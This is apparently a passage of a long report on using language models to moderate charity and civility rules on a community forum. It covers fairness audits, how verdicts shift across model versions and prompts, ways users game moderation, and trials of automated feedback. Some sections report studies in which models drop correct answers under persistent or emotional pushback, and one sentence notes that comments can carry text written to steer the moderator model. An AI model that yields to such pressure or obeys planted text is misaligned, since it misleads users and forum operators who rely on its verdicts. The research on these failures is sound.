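The model treats the two sides exactly alike, but side A broke the rules more often. For that reason alone, side A gets about 50% more flags than side B, and almost half of side B's flags are wrong, compared with less than a third of side A's. Each side can therefore cite correct figures to complain about its treatment.

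Equal flag rates can also hide unequal treatment. If the model had a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2% for side A, it would flag 60 violations and 18 acceptable comments, for a total of 78, the same as for side B. But it would now miss twice as large a share of side A's violations and wrongly flag twice as large a share of side B's acceptable comments.

The forum has to compare recall and false-positive rates by side, a standard researchers call equality of odds. Neither overall flag rates nor precision can replace this comparison.

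Unequal rates of violation do occur in practice. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of electoral toxicity on X, found that Republican posts were more toxic than Democratic ones, while Democratic posts attracted more toxic replies. These overall differences were statistically clear but negligible in size. Both parties' replies were more toxic when directed at the other party, and Republican accounts sent nearly three times as many of these cross-party replies. Which party looks worse therefore depends on whether one measures posts or the replies they attract.

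Hundreds of thousands of replies are too many to label by hand, so toxicity figures on that scale come from software. If the software scores one side's vocabulary more harshly, some of the measured difference between the two sides is the bias that an audit is supposed to detect.

The audit is circular unless it uses human labels that both sides accept. In the Austrian experiment, party names swayed people as well as models, so the labellers should come from both sides and, as far as the text allows, should not see the writer's affiliation. Comments on which the two sides' labellers disagree should get their own row in the results. If the forum drops them, the audit will miss the hard cases, where partisan treatment is most likely.

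The audit also needs many violations. With 100 on one side and 50 on the other, a gap in recall of up to about 14 points could be due to chance. False-positive rates are easier to compare because acceptable comments are plentiful, and in this example the audit could detect a gap of 2 points. It would still miss an effect as small as the one from the Republican prefix.

### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

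A model can treat both sides alike and still treat individual writers arbitrarily. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) showed this with an older kind of system in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They repeatedly trained small language models to detect toxic comments, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but the verdict on about 30% of comments depended on the seed.

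The models conflicted even on comments about which the human annotators were unanimous. Some of this conflict would be harmless if it were limited to comments that people also find ambiguous. The models also conflicted more often on text about LGBTQ topics than on text tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

These results now matter mainly to forums that train their own classifiers. Gomez and colleagues mention one remedy from earlier research, which is to train several models and take a majority vote. A forum that uses policy-as-prompt picks a provider, a version and a wording instead of a seed, but its reasons for those choices may be almost as thin. Asking the model how sure it is won't identify the arbitrary verdicts, either. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found the models in their test so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable.

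### Changes of version, software and prompt

In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) varied these choices one at a time. They used about 71,000 pairs, each consisting of a forum post and a comment challenging it, from Reddit and Moltbook, a discussion site organised by topic. The model had to reply to the challenge or decline, and the researchers recorded how often it declined.

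The results come from replies to challenges, not from flags. In the version comparison, the model stood in for the original poster rather than a moderator. The results are therefore evidence of how unstable a model's behaviour on a forum can be, but they don't measure how many moderation verdicts would change.

GPT-5.4 declined 12.6% of the time and its successor, GPT-5.5, 40.5%, a change of 27.9 percentage points. The change was 3.3 points on r/buildapc, where people discuss building computers, but 50.3 points on r/Showerthoughts, a community for idle musings. A forum could easily miss a change that large if it tested the new version on an unrepresentative sample.

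The 27.9-point gap between the two versions also depended on the prompt. When a different wording told the model that it could choose not to respond, GPT-5.4 declined 3.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 declined 6.8%.

In a similar comparison for Claude, Anthropic's command-line tool, Claude Code, declined 32% of challenges on r/buildapc when it ran its default model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 7% when the researchers specified Opus 4.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 12.5 points of this 25-point gap to the surrounding software, 10 to its default instructions and only 2.5 to the model version. The split is rough because it rests on about 40 cases per condition, and the gap nearly disappeared on the Moltbook communities they checked. Even so, holding the model version constant would probably have left most of the r/buildapc gap in place.

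The name of the community had a still larger effect. Zhang and colleagues kept the posts and challenges the same but told the models that they came from different communities. Depending on the community named, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 43% to 98% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, declined 10% to 75% of the time. Some of this variation comes from following the prompt, which asked for a response typical of the named community. But the prompt identified the community only by name, so the models must have inferred its norms from their own associations. A moderation prompt that names the forum may bring in similar assumptions alongside the written rules, and a matched-pair test that changes only the name would reveal them.

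Clear instructions reduce the differences between models, but only if they leave nothing to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared replies under no policy, an order to decline every challenge, and a policy that required judgement. Under the judgement policy, the model had to answer challenges that raised a substantive point but could decline those in bad faith, off topic or otherwise dismissible.

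| Model | Declined with no policy | Declined under the judgement policy | Declined when told always to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 66.5% | 93.5% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 12.3% | 40.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 31.7% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0% | 33.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% |

When ordered to decline, all six models were within 7 points of each other. Under the judgement policy, they were up to 66.5 points apart, more than with no policy. This comparison is a little unfair to the models other than Claude, because the researchers had fitted the policy's text to data from Claude and the policy permitted silence without requiring it. Without Llama 3.1 8B, which behaved as if there were no policy, the spread is about 35 points.

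The rule "Respond to the strongest plausible interpretation" is much more like the judgement policy than like a flat order. A forum that switches to another provider's model should expect a different amount of moderation even if its charity rules stay the same, and it can't assume the change will affect both sides equally.

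## Attempts to game the moderator

People on a forum adapt to whatever enforces its rules. Some hide their contempt behind good manners, file false reports against their opponents, or dispute a decision until it changes. Human moderators have always had to deal with these tactics. A newer one is to have another model rewrite a comment so that it passes, which people can do with little effort.

### Hostility in polite form

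In the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the congratulation casts doubt on whether the child is his. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a test from lines like this one and based the labels on 47 hours of an expert's commentary. One task is to classify a line as genuinely polite, mock-polite or openly rude. Another is to choose the speaker's real intention from four options.

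| Model | Polite, mock-polite or rude | Speaker's intention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 25% |

The best current models are far ahead of GPT-5, so older findings that models miss veiled insults need rechecking. But 89.6% is the accuracy over all three categories, not the share of polite attacks that the model caught. The drama is also famous, and Qwen3.8-Max probably relied in part on knowing the story, because its accuracy fell from 68% to 58% when the researchers renamed the characters. GPT-6 Astra may have had the same help, which it wouldn't have when moderating posts by the residents of a small town.

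When Kang and colleagues added a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points for all three models they tried this on. None of the three was a leading model, but the result fits the earlier finding that definitions hardly helped GPT-4 recognise fallacies. Adding a short excerpt from the expert's commentary raised one model's accuracy from 66% to 85%, but the excerpt largely revealed the answer.

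People find veiled hostility harder to identify too. In *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), three Persian speakers labelled 10,000 tweets. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. They agreed least, at 0.43, on hostility expressed through a cultural or historical reference, which was also the most common kind. Detection models also did worse on implicit hate. Part of the difficulty is that the clues to implicit hate differ from the clues to open hate. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) cites research in which information about the people and groups named in a comment improved detection of open hate but worsened detection of implicit hate.

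Making the model more sensitive is a poor response to gaming. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.1 caught most hate speech only at very low precision, and the false alarms came mainly from profane or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. A town forum that lowered its cut-off to catch the polite sneer would probably flag the angry but accurate reply about the 4,000 students first. Models also give surface politeness too much credit. Experts consulted for *T-FIX* (2025) trusted a model to recognise "please" and "thank you" but found that it overrated hedges such as "I think" and "maybe".

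A forum can instead have the model spell out what a comment implies before judging it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) reports that such reasoning helps with complex cases but is expensive and prone to fabrication. Fabrication is an awkward fault when enforcing a charity rule, because a model that searches every compliment for a hidden insult is itself reading people uncharitably.

Endless questions are even harder to moderate, because charity norms encourage them. Suppose someone asks the resident which rents have risen, then where the figure comes from, then whether that source is reliable, and continues for nine rounds without acknowledging an answer, though each question is fair on its own. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language tests, includes annotator instructions that define an insincere question as one meant to make a statement rather than get helpful answers. The signs they list,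 such as an exaggerated tone or an absurd premise, are all visible in a single question, and the ninth question about rents would show none of them.

Judging a pattern of conduct is the better defence, and the Reddit moderators in Heitmayer's interviews already do this. It makes even a weak detector useful. Suppose the detector flags 30% of a habitual needler's comments and 5% of an ordinary member's, and a human reviews anyone with at least four flags in 20 comments. If the flags are independent, the needler has an 89% chance of being reviewed and the ordinary member less than 2%.

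Referring members based on their past flags harms people whose posts the model regularly misclassifies. Someone whose dry humour is flagged 15% of the time has a 35% chance of being referred, even without sneering at anyone. The forum also has to keep a history of each member's flags, which some members will reasonably dislike, and old flags should expire. *Moderating Harm* (2025) notes that platforms rarely use conversation history at scale, although researchers have often proposed it.

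### The rule as a weapon

Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to get accounts or content wrongly removed by abusing its reporting systems, usually to silence someone. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* describes a Pakistan-based network that urged people to report accounts critical of Islam or the Pakistani government. Facebook suspended 453 accounts in connection with the network in August 2020. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes the removal of another such network in Vietnam.

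New rules seem especially easy to abuse. According to Techdirt's *Twitter admits it messed up suspending accounts under new policy* (2021), white nationalists used a new Twitter rule on images of people to report activists who had photographed their rallies. Twitter admitted it had suspended accounts by mistake after receiving a large number of coordinated, malicious reports. A forum that introduces a rule against strawmanning should expect similar abuse on a smaller scale, since almost any criticism can be called a strawman.

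User reports can also be biased when nobody coordinates them. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) ran five experiments in which Americans read invented comments and flagged the ones they would normally report. They found that people were 17% to 63% more likely to report abuse aimed at their own side. The 63% figure, from an experiment on abortion, compares odds, which makes the gap sound larger than it was. People in that experiment reported 65% of the abuse aimed at women who shared their view and 54% of equivalent abuse aimed at the other side. In the experiment on party politics, only Republicans showed the bias.

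Participants seldom reported mild criticism, but their bias in reporting it was proportionally larger. In the abortion experiment, they reported 5% of mild criticism of their own side and 1% of mild criticism of the other. Suppose 900 supporters of the flats and 100 opponents read a thread and report at those rates. A mild criticism of the supporters would get about 46 reports, and the same criticism of the opponents about 14. A forum that automatically hides comments after 20 reports would hide only the criticism of the majority.

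A moderator model helps against malicious reports if the forum uses a report only to trigger a review and hides the number of complaints from the model. Unlike a volunteer, it can check 300 reports overnight. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents raised the danger of malicious flagging, and some of them asked platforms to verify each flag. But hiding the number of complaints removes useful information, because a dozen honest reports may mean that a comment refers to something the model has no information about. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that most reports on Yahoo Answers were valid, although human inspectors checked them all, which may have discouraged abuse.

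Mass reporting remains a problem even when the model checks every report, because each check is another chance to make a mistake. If opponents report all 200 of someone's acceptable comments to a model with a 5% false-positive rate, it will wrongly uphold about ten of the reports, while someone whose equally good comments go unreported will have a clean record. Correct verdicts can also be unfair if only one side's breaches get reported. The forum should run the same check on a sample of unreported comments from the same threads, although this takes more computing and will find breaches that nobody had minded.

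A user can exploit a moderator that judges each comment separately by provoking an opponent into breaking the rules. Suppose a user politely needles an opponent six times, the opponent finally swears, and the user reports the swearing. A model that receives only the reported comment will flag the opponent, which is correct under the rule. Giving it the preceding exchange would help, but then the forum has to decide how far provocation excuses a breach, and people will start claiming provocation whenever they lose their temper. Human moderators face the same choice, and they too may see only the outburst if that is all anyone reports.

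In the worst cases, the moderator is used against someone who has done nothing wrong. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* describes five journalists and activists in Bangladesh who lost their Facebook accounts in May 2026 shortly after strangers contacted them. Where Meta gave a reason, it cited sexual solicitation or human exploitation. Dismislab suspects that political opponents manufactured the apparent breaches. It couldn't establish whether automated enforcement caused the suspensions, and Meta didn't answer its questions. The case is still a good reason to check who wrote the offending text before punishing anyone for the conversation.

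A forum can require users who report being strawmanned to quote both their own sentence and the sentence that misrepresents it. The model can then compare the two, and dismiss accusations that come without quotations. This requirement will deter some honest users who don't want to search for the passage. It also won't help when a whole comment distorts someone's position, so moderators would need to allow exceptions.

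### Arguing with the verdict

Newer models hold out longer than GPT-3.5, which gave in at the first objection, but *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that many eventually give in. In the study, one model played a mistaken user who never concedes and argued with the tested model for up to 25 turns. Half the 200 conversations for each tested model began with a question that assumed something false, and half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations in which the tested model eventually endorsed the assumption. That share includes the 2% to 8% of false assumptions that a model failed to correct at the start.

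| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Emotional appeals weakened a model's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for faulty logic. In the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning usually still contained the right answer when the model gave in. A reversal after a long argument is therefore poor evidence that the argument was sound.

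*Truth or Sophistry?* tested shorter disputes with a benchmark called LoFa. It used only factual questions that a model had answered correctly and on which it had also resisted a false claim made without an argument. It then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer. On average, DeepSeek-V3 avoided switching to the wrong answer 89% of the time, GPT-4 84% and Llama 3.1 405B 77%. All three models are now old. Straw man arguments were among the more effective, and Llama resisted only 57% of them. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to straw men by 13 points on one set of questions, the largest gain for any fallacy, but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority.

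*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) gave five open-weight models arguments for one side of 30 disputed questions in history, politics and religion. It is the study closest to an appeal about condescension in that neither can be settled by looking up a fact. Most answers didn't move towards the side argued for, but how many did depended heavily on the format. When asked the question directly, gpt-oss-120b switched to that side on between 7% and 53% of the topics, depending on how it had to answer and how the arguments were laid out. When the models had to confirm a stated view with a yes or no, none switched on any topic. Arguments taken from a different question had less effect, so the models were responding at least partly to content.

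Appeals exist so that a model can reverse its verdict when it has wrongly flagged someone, but the person appealing supplies only one side of the dispute. None of these experiments involved a moderation verdict, so their rates don't carry over. Verdicts about charity could be easier to overturn than factual answers, because the model has less to base them on. They could also be harder to overturn if training has made the model firm about rudeness, as it seems to have made models firmer about stereotypes.

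The way a forum presents an appeal also matters. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models a rival answer to a multiple-choice question, either as a user's objection in the same conversation or alongside the original answer for a neutral comparison. Seven of the eight models accepted the rival answer more often when it came as an objection. A flat assertion that another answer was right worked better on average than a full argument.

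The neutral comparison cut the share of correct answers that GPT-4.1 abandoned from 24% to 13%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers the model gave up from 49% to 40%. If half of 100 appealed verdicts were wrong, GPT-4.1 would end with about 63 right either way. A fresh hearing would protect more sound verdicts but also reject more people with a good case, though it did improve accuracy somewhat on average across the eight models. It still seems worth doing, because it keeps people from winning through persistence. The forum can give the model one written statement, the original comment and the rule, and ask for a new verdict without continuing the conversation. People who explain themselves badly the first time will lose out, so they need some route to a human. Human moderators also get worn down by the twentieth message, but they can stop replying, whereas a forum that uses a model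 has to build that limit into its software.

### Comments rewritten to pass

Anyone can now ask a language model to reword a rude comment so that it seems acceptable. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), human raters preferred the models' polite wording to other people's. The study didn't examine whether a comment that breaks a forum's rules still breaks them after it is reworded. Comments can also contain text written to steer the moderator model, a known risk that no prompt eliminates.

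Rewriting the reply about the students would improve the thread by removing the insult and keeping the objection. The cancer remark might become "I do wonder whether our town can recover while people with your outlook remain part of it," which still presents the resident as a threat to be removed. The strawman about planning rules was already courteous, so changing its tone would not correct the misrepresentation.

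The defence against politely worded attacks is to have the model judge what a comment claims about other people and their views, and ignore how politely it is phrased. For vilification, the model can restate the claim bluntly and apply the rule to that version, though the restatement may add something the writer didn't mean. Mockery is less of a problem, because softening a joke enough to pass moderation often makes it unfunny.

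A forum could also forbid AI-edited comments, as Hacker News does. Such a ban is hard to enforce without falsely accusing people who write formally, and it takes a useful tool away from anyone arguing in a second language. It would also stop the angry tenant from getting help to say the same thing more calmly, as the civility rule requires.

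## Experiments on how people argue under automated feedback

Forum operators who want to know whether automated feedback works have four things to check: whether the posted text changes, whether the person later writes differently without help, whether other people respond better, and whether anyone leaves or falls silent. Suppose the town forum's software holds back the joke about the YouTube school of town planning and suggests a milder reply. The writer may post the suggestion, then sneer at somebody else a week later when no advice appears. The resident may answer the milder reply more warmly, or may find it stilted. The writer may also get fed up and stop posting.

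Randomised trials are good at answering such questions because chance decides who gets the feedback. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the feedback. But most trials measured only one or two of the four outcomes, and most used old language models or none at all.

### A trial of feedback on humility

D'Alonzo and colleagues ran the trial closest to a charity rule. They preregistered it by publishing their analysis plan in advance. They enrolled 513 American social media users through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and analysed the 355 who finished the task and passed the attention checks. Each person discussed abortion, climate change or immigration, depending on which they had the most extreme opinion about, and had to leave at least two comments under each of two posts that opposed their view.

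AI characters with invented biographies, such as a retired park ranger from Arizona, answered the comments. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to characters who were all humble, all neutral or all arrogant. Separately, they randomly assigned about half the participants to receive feedback, which worked like this:

1. The participant submits a comment, and GPT-4.1 classifies it as humble, neutral or arrogant.
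2. A humble comment appears at once. The software holds back a neutral or arrogant one.
3. A second GPT-4.1 prompt picks one quality of humility that the comment could show better, explains it in a sentence and rewrites the comment to include it.
4. The participant posts the original, the model's version or a revision of their own.

Feedback raised people's average score by 0.25 (standard error 0.04) on the team's scale from −1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble). That is equivalent to one comment in four moving up a step, from arrogant to neutral or neutral to humble. The averages below follow from the published regression.

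| AI respondents | Average humility without feedback | Average humility with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humble | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Neutral | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Arrogant | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

People who got feedback while arguing with arrogant characters posted humbler comments than people who got no feedback while arguing with humble characters. Feedback seems to have worked about twice as well when the characters were humble or arrogant as when they were neutral, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

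Participants also rated their own humility before and after the discussion, answering eight questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Feedback changed these ratings by 0.00 points. It also made no significant difference to how much people wrote, although the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. People without feedback posted about seven comments on average, and people with it posted 0.13 fewer. The margin of error allows for a drop of about 10%.

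### What the humility score leaves open

GPT-4.1 flagged at least one comment from 170 of the 175 people in the feedback group, because both neutral and arrogant comments triggered feedback. Of the Reddit comments the team had labelled by hand, 79% were neutral or arrogant. A forum that copied this design might therefore interrupt about four in five comments, which few members would tolerate.

The 0.25 gain also combines the removal of contempt, which a charity rule requires, with the addition of humble phrases, which it doesn't. Changing "Rents will fall if we build more" to "I think rents will fall if we build more, though I may be missing something" would probably raise the score by a step, although the first version broke no rule. The trial's main result doesn't show how much each kind of change contributed, so it is hard to predict what would happen if a forum gave feedback only on arrogant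 comments.

Some uncharitable comments would get no feedback. For example, "I respect your view, but I can't agree that we should scrap planning rules altogether" is uncharitable if the other person never proposed scrapping them all. But it is in the first person, shows no contempt and acknowledges the other side. GPT-4.1 would probably have classified it as humble and let it through, since the classification prompt contained only the comment.

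The outcome measure is a more serious problem. The same GPT-4.1 classifier that decided who got feedback also scored the posted comments, and the prompt that produced the rewrites defined humility in almost the same words as the classifier did. When a participant pasted in the suggested text, GPT-4.1 was in effect scoring its own writing. The result still shows that people were willing to post humbler text, since they could have insisted on the original, but human readers might not have noticed as large a difference.

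D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that their estimate is conservative because the classifier tends to mistake both humble and arrogant comments for neutral ones. This is reasonable if the classifier makes the same errors in both groups. But if GPT-4.1 recognises humility more reliably in its own phrasing than in people's, the errors would exaggerate the effect of feedback. Human raters who didn't know which comments came from the feedback group could settle this fairly cheaply.

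The participants also knew that they were talking to bots, so they had no reputation to protect and no real opponent. In a live thread, an opponent could easily use an admission such as "I may be missing something" against the person who wrote it. D'Alonzo and colleagues raise a similar worry, that making humble people humbler could leave more room for extreme voices. Their trial couldn't test this because the characters kept the same demeanour whatever the participant wrote.

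### Whether the posted text changes

A much larger trial on a real platform found a smaller effect. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports on a six-week trial in early 2021 in which Twitter asked some people to reconsider offensive replies before posting them. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. Half of the 219,052 users in the trial never saw the prompt. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, identified the offensive replies. The prompt let people post, edit or delete their reply but didn't suggest new wording.

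People in the prompted group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies, averaging 5.80 each over the six weeks compared with 6.20 in the other group. Most prompts did not change the text. The researchers estimated the split between the two kinds of edit below by labelling 100 edited replies.

| What people did when prompted | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Posted the reply unchanged | 69% |
| Deleted it | 9% |
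| Edited it to be less offensive | 8% |
| Edited it without making it less offensive | 14% |

In the last group, people mostly changed nothing of substance or put asterisks in a swear word, and a few made the reply worse. A similarly superficial edit under a charity rule would be adding "with respect" to a strawman argument.

Twitter's classifier was more precise than one enforcing a charity rule will probably be. In a sample of the replies it had selected, a majority of human annotators judged 95% of the replies toxic. GPT-4.1's precision on arrogance was only 55% in the accuracy test. If nearly half of all prompts went to people who had been fair, those people would have good reason to ignore the next one, and the effect could be well below 6%.

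People are more willing to change their text when software suggests changes without implying that they did something wrong. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for live text conversations. In one of two conditions, GPT-3 gave one partner three alternative versions of the message they were about to send. One restated the other person's point, one affirmed that the other person was entitled to their view, and one was simply more polite. The suggestions appeared at every other turn regardless of what the message said, so they didn't imply that the sender had broken a rule.

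Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two thirds. But they also give 899 as the total number of messages replaced, which is exactly half of 1,798, so the acceptance rate is uncertain. The versions people chose contained more acknowledgement, agreement and hedging than the originals. Both covered the same topics in the same proportions, but comparing topics can't detect a rewording that reverses someone's position.

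The subject of a discussion also affects how people use feedback. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into live groups of five and gave some groups an optional tool that commented on their drafts. In a discussion of cats and dogs, people who used the tool posted their drafts unchanged 42% of the time. In a discussion of universal basic income, the most common kind of revision was to the argument itself. This suggests that people take advice more seriously in discussions where charity is hardest, although the tool gave general feedback and didn't enforce any norm.

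Simple software may be enough to enforce a concrete rule. Reddit's Post Guidance checks a draft against keywords and text patterns that a community's moderators choose, then shows a message or blocks the post until the writer fixes it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 97,616 people in 33 communities in summer 2023 that followed each person for 28 days.

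| Posts over 28 days | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Still up after the moderation period | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, yet 5.8% more of their posts survived. Automatic removals fell by 35%. Removals by human moderators didn't change significantly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people gave up on posts that broke the rules while others learned from the message how to get the same post past the filter, and that these effects cancelled out. Among people who submitted anything, those with guidance had 18% more removals by moderators. That fits this explanation, but guidance also changed who submitted, so the two groups of submitters may have differed from the start.

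Most of these rules covered things like whether a title ends with a question mark, so the writer can see what is wrong and can't reasonably dispute it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning could extend the method to rules like "Be kind", but a writer who doesn't think their reply was unkind has no clear error to fix.

A forum can also remind everyone of its rules without judging any comment. Matias (2019) tested this in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*. According to Katsaros and colleagues, displaying the rules on Reddit's science forum made new members more likely to follow them. This method needs no language model and cannot wrongly flag anyone, so a forum should probably try it first. It may do less for long-standing members who break rules they already know.

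### Whether people write differently later

The Twitter trial provides some evidence that the effect of prompting lasts beyond a single prompt. The researchers counted each offensive draft before a prompt could affect it. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second offensive draft, and 12.9% fewer wrote at least five. Some people may have become more careful. Others may have had fewer quarrels to continue because they had deleted replies that would have prolonged them.

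Neither explanation shows that people would write better without help. The prompts stayed on for all six weeks, so a person drafting a fourth reply had reason to expect another prompt. The researchers would have had to turn the prompts off for some users and keep counting to find out whether the habit lasted.

Prompts also became less effective with repetition. People deleted 11% of the replies that triggered their first prompt, and they became more likely to post the original with each later prompt. The same thing happened among people who received five or more prompts, so easily persuaded people dropping out of the data can't explain it. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the wording and design from time to time. That may help if people have stopped noticing the prompts, but it won't help if they have read and rejected them.

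*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on Reddit that tested lasting change more directly and found none. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven large communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people whose comments had been removed by moderators or their software, and also rated as toxic by Perspective, to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. About 12% (893 people) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned some to no conversation and the rest to one of several versions of the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 and later on GPT-4.

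One version had the community's rules in its prompt and was told to emphasise them. Another told stories to explain why the comment was inappropriate. Later versions asked people what makes an online conversation productive, or about something they had done online and weren't proud of. None of the versions significantly changed how toxic people's comments were over the next four weeks, or how likely moderators were to remove another of their comments.

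In the second wave of the trial, participants reflected on their own conduct in 34% of the conversations with the chatbot. One called the exchange cathartic and promised to "spread less toxicity online". But the people who reflected didn't improve measurably more than those who didn't, or even than those who were hostile. Remorse expressed to a chatbot may therefore not be a reliable way for a forum to judge whether the chatbot works.

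Foote and colleagues offer several explanations. People may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They may have meant it but failed to follow through, since many already knew their comments were toxic. The people who had good conversations may also have been those who seldom broke the rules, which would leave little room for improvement. The last explanation has some support, because people with a more toxic history were much more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

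The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Twitter needed more than 200,000 people to measure a 6% reduction with confidence, and a trial of 893 could easily miss an effect of that size. The result is still good evidence that one conversation doesn't produce a large change.

When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants in the gun-policy trial again nearly three months later, any effect on their attitudes to opponents had disappeared. This isn't surprising after a single short chat. A forum could repeat its feedback every week, but the Twitter results suggest that people would then give it less attention.

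The only lasting effect was on how people describe themselves. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had 200 people talk to a language model about intellectual humility and another 200 talk to one about an unrelated topic. In the humility conversations, the model explained the idea, asked how it applied to particular situations, and had participants come up with examples from their own lives. The first group's self-rated humility rose by 0.19 points more than the second group's on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later.

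That is a moderate effect, and 14.5% of the people in the humility conversation improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% of the others. But the study didn't observe anyone in an argument. After a conversation about why humility is good, people may rate themselves as humbler without treating their opponents any differently. In the trial by D'Alonzo and colleagues, people posted humbler comments but their self-ratings didn't change. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for looking at what people post.

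### Whether other people respond better

The gun-policy trial has the best evidence because both people in each conversation were real. When one person received at least one suggestion, their partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. These partners were also 2.5 points more willing to respect people who disagreed with them about guns, and about 6 points more willing if the conversation lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions.

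Feeling understood is close to what The Motte's rule on representing other people's views requires, but as Stevens's argument suggests, someone can feel understood by a courteous partner who has their argument slightly wrong. Still, no other trial in this group surveyed recipients about whether they felt understood.

The people who received the suggestions didn't rate the conversation higher themselves, but they too became more respectful of opponents in general. Neither side changed its position on gun laws more than people in ordinary conversations did. This last result should matter to a forum whose members suspect that a moderator model is meant to change their minds.

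The estimate for four suggestions is less reliable than the others. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that reached the full length, so the estimate compares only people who stayed. The comparison is fair only if the suggestions did not affect who left. Argyle and colleagues ran several checks that support this assumption.

On Twitter, 2.9% of the answers to prompted users' replies were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group. The researchers conclude that milder replies lead to milder answers. That may well be true, but the comparison isn't fully randomised, because some prompted users had deleted their replies and nobody could answer them. If those were the nastiest replies, the remaining ones would have attracted fewer offensive answers even if the prompt hadn't improved any of them.

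D'Alonzo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that feedback to one member could improve the comments of members who never receive any. Compared with neutral AI characters, arrogant ones lowered the humility of participants' comments by 0.12 and humble ones raised it by 0.10. The gap of 0.22 is nearly as large as the effect of feedback. Applying this result to forums assumes that people react to one another as they do to AI characters. The characters in the trial were also uniformly humble or arrogant, and one improved comment in a mixed thread would presumably have far less influence.

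Møller and colleagues found signs of harm when they tested four AI tools: feedback on drafts, ready-made replies, conversation starters and an open-ended chat assistant. All four made comments longer and led to more dislikes. People in the groups with draft feedback rated the replies they received lower than people in groups without AI did, but they also felt closer to the other participants' values.

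Several differences could explain why Argyle and colleagues found a benefit where Møller and colleagues found harm. The suggestions in the gun-policy trial were designed to make the other person feel understood, while the draft feedback was meant to improve comments generally. Two people talking to each other also have to pay attention to each other, while five people in a ten-minute group chat may find longer comments tiresome.

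Suspicion of AI may also have played a part. The gun-policy conversations took place in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, when few people would have wondered whether a considerate message came from a machine. In the later trial, participants in the draft feedback groups thought that 39% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in groups without AI tools. Participants described the AI text they noticed as robotic and generic. If "I can see you care a lot about this" now makes readers think of a chatbot, it may no longer make them feel understood. A forum would therefore do better to point out the problem and let people fix it in their own words.

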